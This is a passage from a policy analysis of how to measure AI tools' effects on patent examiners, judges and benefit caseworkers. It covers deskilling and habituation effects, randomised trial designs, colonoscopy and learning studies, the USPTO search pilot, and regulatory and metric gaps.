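| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time users with people who have never had the tool | $Y_{01}-Y_{00}$ | +8 points |
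| Habituation | Long-term users with first-time users | $Y_{11}-Y_{01}$ | −2 points |
| Global | Long-term users with people who have never had the tool | $Y_{11}-Y_{00}$ | +6 points |
| Skilling | Long-term users who have just lost the tool with people who have never had it | $Y_{10}-Y_{00}$ | −4 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because $Y_{01}$ cancels out:

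$$(Y_{01}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{01})=Y_{11}-Y_{00}.$$

This sum does not include the skilling effect, so an office can know the other three effects exactly and still not know whether its examiners are losing skill.

Reduced effort lowers the habituation effect, but examiners also get better at using a tool with practice, which raises it. A habituation effect of zero could therefore hide a good deal of carelessness. The skilling effect can be negative because examiners lost an ability or because they never acquired it, and an office can distinguish the two by measuring experienced examiners and newcomers separately. Habit can also make the skilling effect negative. Someone used to automatic warnings may read a file less carefully on the first day without them and recover within weeks. Retesting the same people after a month without the tool would help to show whether they had lost an ability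 or only the habit of reading carefully.

Ignoring the skilling effect can make a tool look more helpful than it is. If this office switched the tool off for half of its long-term users, it would find 86% accuracy with the tool and 76% without it. Only six points of that gap are the tool's benefit, and the other four come from the examiners' loss of skill.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In this example, the tool raises accuracy by six points when it is available and lowers it by four when it is not, so average accuracy would fall only if examiners had to work without it on more than 60% of files. A greater worry than brief outages is that the office will run short of people who can train newcomers, produce reference labels, or notice when the tool starts to go wrong.

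The four effects also help to explain changes over time. Suppose the global effect is nine points in a tool's first month and six a year later. If the immediate effect for someone who starts using the tool in the later month is eight points, one point of the decline does not come from repeated use. Cases may have become easier, for example, leaving less room for the tool to improve decisions. Habituation accounts for the other two points.

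### Switching access on and off by lottery

An ordinary trial that gives half the examiners a tool for a year can measure only the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to measure all four effects. A lottery decides which examiners always have the tool, which never have it, which start later and which stop early.

In a trial with two half-years, these four groups match the rows of the first table during the second half. Examiners who start in July are the first-time users, and those who lose the tool in July are the long-term users without it. Because a lottery forms the groups and they all work in the same months, the differences between them give all four effects. A longer trial has several starting and stopping dates, so examiners who haven't started yet count with those who never have the tool, and examiners who haven't stopped yet count with those who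 always have it.

The drawback is that each comparison has a smaller group. Wang and Baiocchi derive the allocation that minimizes the worst-case total error across the four effects. With 400 examiners and two periods, about 125 would never have the tool, 102 would always have it, 102 would start late and 71 would stop early. If reviewers check 25 files per examiner in the second period, under the same assumptions as in the earlier trial with 400 patent examiners, the smallest reliably detectable effects would be as follows.

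| Effect | Examiners compared | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 102 and 125 | 4.4 points |
| Habituation | 102 and 102 | 4.7 points |
| Global | 102 and 125 | 4.4 points |
| Skilling | 71 and 125 | 4.9 points |

The simpler trial could detect a global effect of 3.3 points with the same number of people. To match that, the double wedge would need about 710 examiners. It would need about 610 to detect a four-point loss of skill, and nearly 2,200 to detect a two-point habituation effect. Adding periods would reduce the share of examiners who contribute to the estimate of the global effect, from 57% in the two-period trial to 27% in the last of five periods.

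The design also assumes that examiners don't influence each other and that the tool stays the same throughout. A language model that its developer updates every few months would violate the second assumption unless the office kept using one version.

Few researchers have looked for these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, and only 51 (19%) examined whether the tool's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the tool was removed. Yet every trial included people who used the tool more than once. The median trial had 28 decisions per person, too few to show the effect of years of reliance. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI research tool extracted the data and one researcher checked it, correcting this item 36 times.

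### Learning from outages and staged rollouts

An agency that cannot run such a trial may be able to approximate it by introducing the tool in stages, provided cases reach examiners almost at random. Comparing examiners who have just received the tool with those still waiting for it gives the immediate effect. Comparing the new users with examiners who have had it for a year gives the habituation effect. The agency cannot measure the skilling effect this way, because nobody loses the tool in a normal rollout.

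An outage can fill that gap. Suppose office A has had a tool for a year and office B is still waiting. Before the rollout, A's examiners decided 82% of files correctly and B's 80%. During a two-day outage, A's examiners get 77% right, while B's get 81%. Allowing for the original difference between the offices, the estimated skilling effect is

$$(77-81)-(82-80)=-6\text{ points}.$$

The comparison with office B is essential. If every examiner already has the tool, an outage shows how much worse they do without it, but not how well they would have done if they had never had it.

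Outages have other drawbacks as evidence. Examiners may put hard files aside until the tool returns, so researchers should follow every file that arrives during the outage. A failure that also takes down ordinary search would make examiners look less skilled than they are. An outage may also be too short. In two working days, a court attorney who spends four minutes on each file could decide about 240 default judgments, but a patent examiner with 20 hours per application would not finish one. Patent offices would need planned breaks from the tool, each lasting several weeks and starting on a randomly chosen date.

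### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

From late 2021, as part of a larger trial, four Polish clinics used AI to find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, much like planned outages. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors did on the days without it.

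The study covered 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

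This would be a skilling effect of −6 points if nothing else had changed. But no group of doctors went without AI throughout, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from other changes that winter. For example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that fatigue or lack of time could explain the decline. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

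The results with AI switched on give another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about three points higher than their rate without AI in the same months, but about three points lower than their rate before AI was introduced, although the second difference was not statistically significant. If AI exposure explains the whole decline, these doctors did no better with the tool than they had before it was introduced. That would be surprising, because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such tools raise detection by about eight points. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both of the later rates.

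Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some of those trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it had already come to depend on it. Comparing 86% with 76% in the example of the four groups makes the same mistake. Their explanation is a serious possibility, but their before-and-after study of 19 doctors can't settle it. The study also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per patient, which matter more for health.

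*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
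|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, a decline of about five points is within the margin of error. They also gained nothing from the tool while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their final phase came about 17 months after the first, on average, and doctors at that stage might have improved anyway. Without a group that never used AI, researchers can't tell whether these doctors learned as much as they would have without it. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

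The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the problem is closer to reduced effort than to lost ability. An office that uses AI every day would still have the problem, but could reverse it fairly easily.

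A longer study also found no decline in unaided detection. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the team included developers of the AI system, and over three years the doctors could have improved for other reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

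### Experiments on learning with AI

Experiments with people learning something new have the comparison group that the colonoscopy studies lack. Researchers give AI to a randomly chosen group, then take it away and test everyone without it. The difference in scores between those who had AI and those who didn't is a skilling effect.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had online participants practise fractions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In one experiment, people who had used AI later solved 57% of problems alone, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly during practice, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened people before they had any help, the gap shrank from 17 percentage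 points to six. It was still statistically significant, after a session of only about 15 minutes.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI assistance. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they did worse on a quiz afterwards. According to Anthropic, the AI company, the largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. This is worrying for adjudication because agencies expect examiners who review AI output to spot its faults.

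Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. That group did better than the rest on tests without AI, on the same day and a week later.

| Experiment | Unaided score after access to AI | Unaided score without earlier AI | Difference |
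|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, repeat experiment | 71% | 77% | −6 points |
| Shen and Tamkin | 50% | 67% | −17 points |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 63.5% | 56.3% | +7.2 points |
| Contractor and Reyes, one week later | 53.9% | 50.0% | +3.9 points |

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that people asked the AI to do different things. In the repeat fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The undergraduates mostly asked for explanations, and the few who had AI write their essays kept less of the benefit. But people in both experiments chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for hints may be more eager to learn.

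A trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students provides better evidence because it compared two versions of the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students in the trial who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later unaided exam than students without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. How an agency sets up a tool may therefore matter as much as whether it has one. For example, a search tool that makes trainees propose search terms before showing its own would leave them more of the thinking than one that immediately produces a ranked list.

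The convenience of AI help may also affect skill. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Later skill was more closely associated with how much reasoning people still did themselves than with how often they asked. Preventing a loss of skill also seems easier than producing a gain. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to stop people handing their thinking to a language model, and concludes that raising their unaided performance above that of people who never had AI remains a further challenge.

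All of these experiments concern newcomers to a task, so they are weak evidence about whether an examiner with 20 years' experience will get worse. Most also lasted only minutes or hours. In a longer study by Barcaui, described by Fan, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent experiments on mathematics, reading and programming do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

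Two trials come closer to legal work, and both found gains. Contractor and Reyes report that in a study by Autor and colleagues, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, access came with training in how to use AI for drafting, so the training may explain some of the improvement. The result for juniors fits the worry about newcomers, although it doesn't show that they lost skill. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later, even without it. Drafting a patent claim or a legal analysis uses some of the skills examiners need, but neither trial tested people who decide cases.

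### What is known about judges and examiners

None of the trials with judges, court clerks or asylum caseworkers measured how well the participants worked after losing the tool. The closest evidence is the Dane County commissioner's impression that he got better at guessing the hidden risk score, a skill useful only if the score is accurate.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 112 federal judges that LawSites reported, found that many were uneasy about "skill atrophy". Their concern is a prediction, and most of them seldom use AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI predicted its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while those who had not overestimated the benefit. Judges with little experience of AI could overestimate or underestimate how much skill they would lose.

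Measuring skill directly would not be very hard where decisions are quick. In the year-long study planned for the Los Angeles court, researchers could decide by lottery which attorneys get the Default Assistant at the start and which at the end. Just before the second group gets it, everyone would review the same 50 labelled files without help. At four minutes a file, this would take each attorney a little over three hours.

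Someone would have to supervise any test of examiners' unaided skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied mathematics students before and after ChatGPT's release, comparing problems that AI could easily solve with problems that it couldn't. After the release, students' performance on the AI-solvable problems, relative to the others, fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones, probably because some students used AI during the unsupervised tests. Attorneys who used a chatbot on their phones during a test could likewise score well despite having lost skill.

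Because the patent office mandates AI search, examiners hired since July 2025 may have had little practice searching without the tool, and no comparable recruits went without it. The office could still create a comparison group for the generative tools it plans to pilot by giving a random half of its next recruits access from the start and the rest access a year later.

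## What stands in the way of such evaluations inside agencies?

The US patent office had a good opportunity to test AI search by lottery in its Automated Search Pilot Program, which opened in October 2025. The program gave some applicants the results of an AI search before an examiner looked at their application. But the office let applicants volunteer instead of choosing them at random, so the pilot could not show what difference the search made. Agencies have several reasons to avoid lotteries, some of them serious, but most affect how to design a trial rather than whether to run one.

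### A pilot with volunteers but no comparison group

The USPTO's notice of the pilot, *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), gave three aims: to learn how early search results affect what applicants do, to see whether the office could produce them on a large scale, and to collect data to decide what to do next. Applicants had to file a petition and pay a fee, which IPWatchdog puts at $450. An AI tool then searched US and foreign patent documents, and the office sent the applicant a list of up to ten, ranked by relevance. The applicant could narrow the claims, ask for a delay, withdraw and recover some fees, or ignore the list. The examiner would also consider the listed documents.

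The USPTO originally wanted at least 1,600 applications for its AI-driven prior art search pilot. It later doubled the target and waived the fee for petitions filed from 23 March 2026, according to Werber (2026) in *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee*. By 16 April it had received 169 petitions and granted 76. That day it extended the pilot to 1 June to gather more information about its effectiveness (USPTO, 2026).

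The pilot has since closed. As of November 2026, the office's web page, also called *Automated Search Pilot Program*, described it as a "proof of concept" but gave no results or final count. *AI Use at the USPTO*, an article by the law firm OBWB, notes that little information has appeared since the closure and suggests that the office ended the pilot for lack of interest. That is plausible, but the article relies on the April figures. Some of the other 93 petitions may still have been pending then, because the office ruled on a petition only after the application's initial processing.

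The patent office promised in its notice to follow GAO's five leading practices for pilots "as applicable", including evaluating outcomes. But the notice described no comparison group, and its only example of data the office might collect was how useful applicants found the list. Such opinions are a poor guide to the tool's effect. One attorney told IPWatchdog that seven of the ten documents on a list "missed the mark by miles", but that list may not be typical. GAO had already found that only two of 14 earlier patent office pilots met all five practices.

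Even with thousands of volunteers, selection bias would have prevented the pilot from isolating the list's effect. Careful applicants might be more likely to volunteer, and might narrow their claims early even without the list. Applicants who suspect their invention isn't new might also volunteer, and examiners would then refuse more of their applications, whatever the list contained.

The office could have avoided this problem by drawing 6,400 eligible applications at random and sending lists for half of them. It already had the text that the tool needed, and applicants didn't have to respond. For an outcome that normally occurs in 20% of applications, such as a particular kind of rejection in the examiner's first letter, the smallest reliably detectable difference would have been about

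$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.2\times0.8}{3{,}200}}=0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. With only 76 applications in each group, it would have been 18 points. The office's own records would show many of these outcomes, so reviewers would have to re-examine applications only to find out whether decisions became more accurate.

An agency can run a sound test with volunteers if it assigns them to groups at random, although the result would apply only to people like them. With 169 petitions, though, the groups would have been far too small.

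### Is a lottery fair to the people whose cases it affects?

One objection is that two people with equally strong claims would get different treatment because of a random draw. Claimants whose examiners lack the tool will get worse decisions if it works, as will claimants whose examiners use it if it misleads them.

But nobody knows before the trial which group will be better off. Agencies also treat people unequally when they introduce tools without a lottery. SSA first gave Insight to staff who volunteered, and the patent office first gave search results only to applicants who paid. A lottery at least gives everyone the same chance. It is easiest to defend when the agency can't give the tool to all its examiners at once, since somebody has to wait anyway.

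The objection is stronger when good evidence already shows that a tool prevents serious errors, or when a mistake is hard to reverse, such as sending a refugee back to danger. An agency can reduce the harm by stopping the trial early if one group does clearly worse. It can also reopen wrongful refusals that reviewers find, as long as the reviewers record the original decision first so that the correction doesn't distort the results.

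Holding back a useful tool for a long study could hurt claimants. Tens of thousands of disabled people have died waiting for benefits in recent years, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*. An agency could instead study the tool while introducing it office by office in random order, which need not slow the rollout much.

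A related objection concerns due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes away someone's property or benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, the Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the government's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, and the value of extra safeguards. A trial provides evidence on the last two. If an examiner could lawfully decide a case with or without the tool, assigning the tool at random is hard to attack as unfair procedure. Due process is a much more serious obstacle to letting software decide alone, or to hiding AI output that a claimant would need to see to challenge a decision.

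### Judges, staff and confidential files

Judges decide cases independently, and many don't want AI involved. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites the survey of 112 federal judges, in which about 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers and another 18% discouraged it. Ordering these judges to use a tool would interfere with their independence. A trial can instead offer the tool to a random half of the judges who volunteer, as the Pakistani trial did on a large scale, and let the judges make every decision. Publishing only group averages would keep anyone from using the results to rank or discipline individual judges.

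Confidentiality is a practical problem because a judge's questions to a chatbot can reveal how the judge is thinking about a case. Ho and Martin point out that a company can still keep these questions when their use for training is switched off. An AI company with a case before the court should not be able to study the judge's questions and adjust its arguments. Patent applications also contain secrets, which federal law requires the patent office to protect.

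Ho and Martin propose a secure system, run by the judiciary, in which judges could compare several companies' models, starting with public records. Contracts would bar the companies from keeping the data or training on it. Stanford runs a similar system for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and some part-time and contract help, and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on models. Researchers could use such a system to run randomised tests on closed cases before any judge used the tool on a live one. Confidentiality limits which tools and reviewers an agency can use, but it is rarely a reason to adopt a tool without testing it, because an agency that can't protect files during a study can't protect them in everyday use either.

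Staff may resist evaluations for good reasons. Patent examiners told GAO that some pilots create unexpected work or add tasks without allowing more time. Examiners may also fear that a study of mistakes will damage their careers, or that any time saved will lead to higher quotas. An agency can give them time for the study and agree with their union to keep individual results out of performance ratings. Keeping results out of ratings would also improve the evidence, because examiners who expect a penalty for each mistake may work unusually carefully until the trial ends.

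The patent office has some experience with controlled tests. In 2022 it set up a research unit, which had 36 experienced examiners in 2024. That year the unit tested how examiners use the lists of earlier patents and literature that applicants submit. One group did its own search before looking at the applicant's list. The other read the list only after deciding whether the invention deserved a patent. In preliminary results, about 93% of examiners in the second group did not change their first letter after reading the list. But the unit is too small to answer most questions about accuracy. If it split its 36 examiners into two equal groups and reviewers checked 25 files from each examiner, it could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, under the assumptions of the trial with 400 examiners.

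### The cost of checking, and software that keeps changing

The second group's procedure suggests a cheaper way to test AI search. Examiners could do their own search and record a decision, then see the AI results and record any change. Reviewers would need to check only the changed decisions, because the tool made no difference to the others. Suppose examiners change 70 of 1,000 decisions, and reviewers find that 45 of the changes correct a mistake and 15 introduce one, while the other ten affect only the reasons. Accuracy has risen by

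$$\frac{45-15}{1{,}000}=3\text{ points},$$

and reviewers have checked 70 applications instead of 1,000. The drawback is that this measures the tool as a second look after a full search. In normal work, examiners may see the AI results first and search less carefully themselves. Only a comparison with examiners who don't expect AI results can detect that.

Agencies already pay for many reviews. GAO reports that patent office supervisors are expected to check at least two pieces of each examiner's work every quarter, which comes to about 71,500 checks a year. Quality specialists also review a random sample of completed work. GAO found that the office had not used the random reviews to measure the effects of changes such as AI search. If the office gave a new tool to examiners chosen by lottery, the same reviews could make up much of the evaluation, provided the reviewers didn't know who had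 the tool.

In 2021 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended that the office regularly select random applications for parallel examination, to monitor how consistent its decisions are. A double-decision study needs this kind of parallel examination. GAO reports that the office has taken steps on the inspector general's recommendations, but the example it gives is a new oversight board rather than parallel examination.

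Developers can also change a model in the middle of a study. Ho and Martin warn that a result produced today may disappear after an update next month, and recommend recording the model and version used. If the model is updated during a randomised trial, the estimate averages over two versions, though the comparison is still fair because the lottery still determines who has the tool. An agency can keep one version throughout a short trial. In a longer one, it can report the results for each version separately and run every new version on files that reviewers have already labelled. That would reveal new mistakes by the tool, but not whether examiners catch them.

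An agency that expects frequent updates to its AI tool could always keep a small random share of examiners off it, rotating them so that nobody goes without it for long. Each new version would then have a comparison group. This design is less helpful for measuring loss of skill, which may take years to appear. By then the agency may be using a very different tool.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule about over-reliance. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, overriding its output and remaining aware of "automation bias", a term the article uses. The high-risk category includes many systems that help courts interpret facts and law, or help public authorities decide on benefits and asylum, but the Act does not list patent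 examination.

An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including those for courts and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 doesn't require a comparison with unaided decisions. A developer could warn users about automation bias without measuring whether the warning works, which is the kind of policy Green criticises. Article 15 requires developers to state how accurate a system is, but not how accurate people are when they use it.

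In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The National Law Review reports that agencies must test such systems before use and assess their expected benefits, performance and continuing effects. The tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies had a year to document their compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

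These requirements do not call for a randomised trial or any other comparison with unaided examiners, although a trial would be an excellent way to meet them. An agency might also argue that a search or summary tool is not a "principal basis" for a decision because an examiner still makes the judgement. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, but an agency that tests only the software may not notice that examiners have begun to rubber-stamp the software's mistakes.

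The National Academy of Social Insurance, a non-profit organisation of experts, set up a task force in 2024 to advise on AI in SSA's disability programmes. *What's at Stake* lists claimants' lawyers, disability advocates, union representatives and Microsoft employees among the task force's members. The task force's first report offers principles that SSA does not have to follow. In the Academy's announcement of the report, its leaders call for careful evaluation and continuing monitoring, and warn SSA not to cut staff on the assumption that AI can make up for the loss. They do not ask for a comparison with unaided decisions, although SSA would need one to know whether AI could safely do so.

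### What agencies count

No rule requires agencies to make a comparison, so whether they do depends largely on what they gain from it. They have strong reasons to focus on speed. Every applicant notices a delay, while a wrongly granted patent mostly harms competitors, who may not learn of it for years. When the USPTO announced that its backlog was shrinking, its director said that cutting waiting times by one week raises a US company's value by about $35,000 on average. Graham reports that the acting commissioner's argument for AI agents is also that they would shorten review.

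Even measures of speed can conflict. GAO reports that the patent backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. An agency that publicises only the drop in the backlog can present its new tools as a success.

The patent office measures errors in ways that make them look rare. GAO found that in fiscal year 2023, between 92% and 98% of patents met each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84% met all four. At that rate, about 58,000 of the 365,000 patents granted the following year would have failed at least one. The office had targets for each requirement but none for meeting all four.

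The measure for individual examiners is even more forgiving. The office divides the errors that supervisors find by all the decisions and other formal letters the examiner issued that year, including those nobody checked. An average examiner issues about 140, and a supervisor usually checks about eight. If all eight contain clear errors, the official error rate is

$$\frac{8}{140}=5.7\%,$$

which is still a pass, because the limit is 6.49%. Suppose an AI tool doubled the share of an examiner's work with clear errors from 25% to 50%. Supervisors would find about four errors instead of two, and the official rate would rise from 1.4% to 2.9%. Supervisors can also leave errors out of the calculation and choose which work to check, and one examiner told GAO that their supervisor let them pick it themselves.

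Examiners receive bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. The office replies that it has given quality and output equal weight in performance ratings since fiscal year 2021, and that surveys show applicants are satisfied with both quality and speed. But 84% of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality in 2023, so the ratings do little to distinguish careful from careless work. Applicant satisfaction is also poor evidence about wrongly granted patents, since the applicants who receive them have little reason to complain.

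A sound evaluation could embarrass an agency by revealing errors that its own figures miss, as happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. It could also show that a tool the agency has already praised makes no difference. An agency can make such results harder to withhold by having outside researchers run the lottery and the labelling, and by committing in advance to publish the findings. Congress could make such evaluations a condition of funding for new AI tools, so that managers would not have to volunteer for a study that might reflect badly on them.
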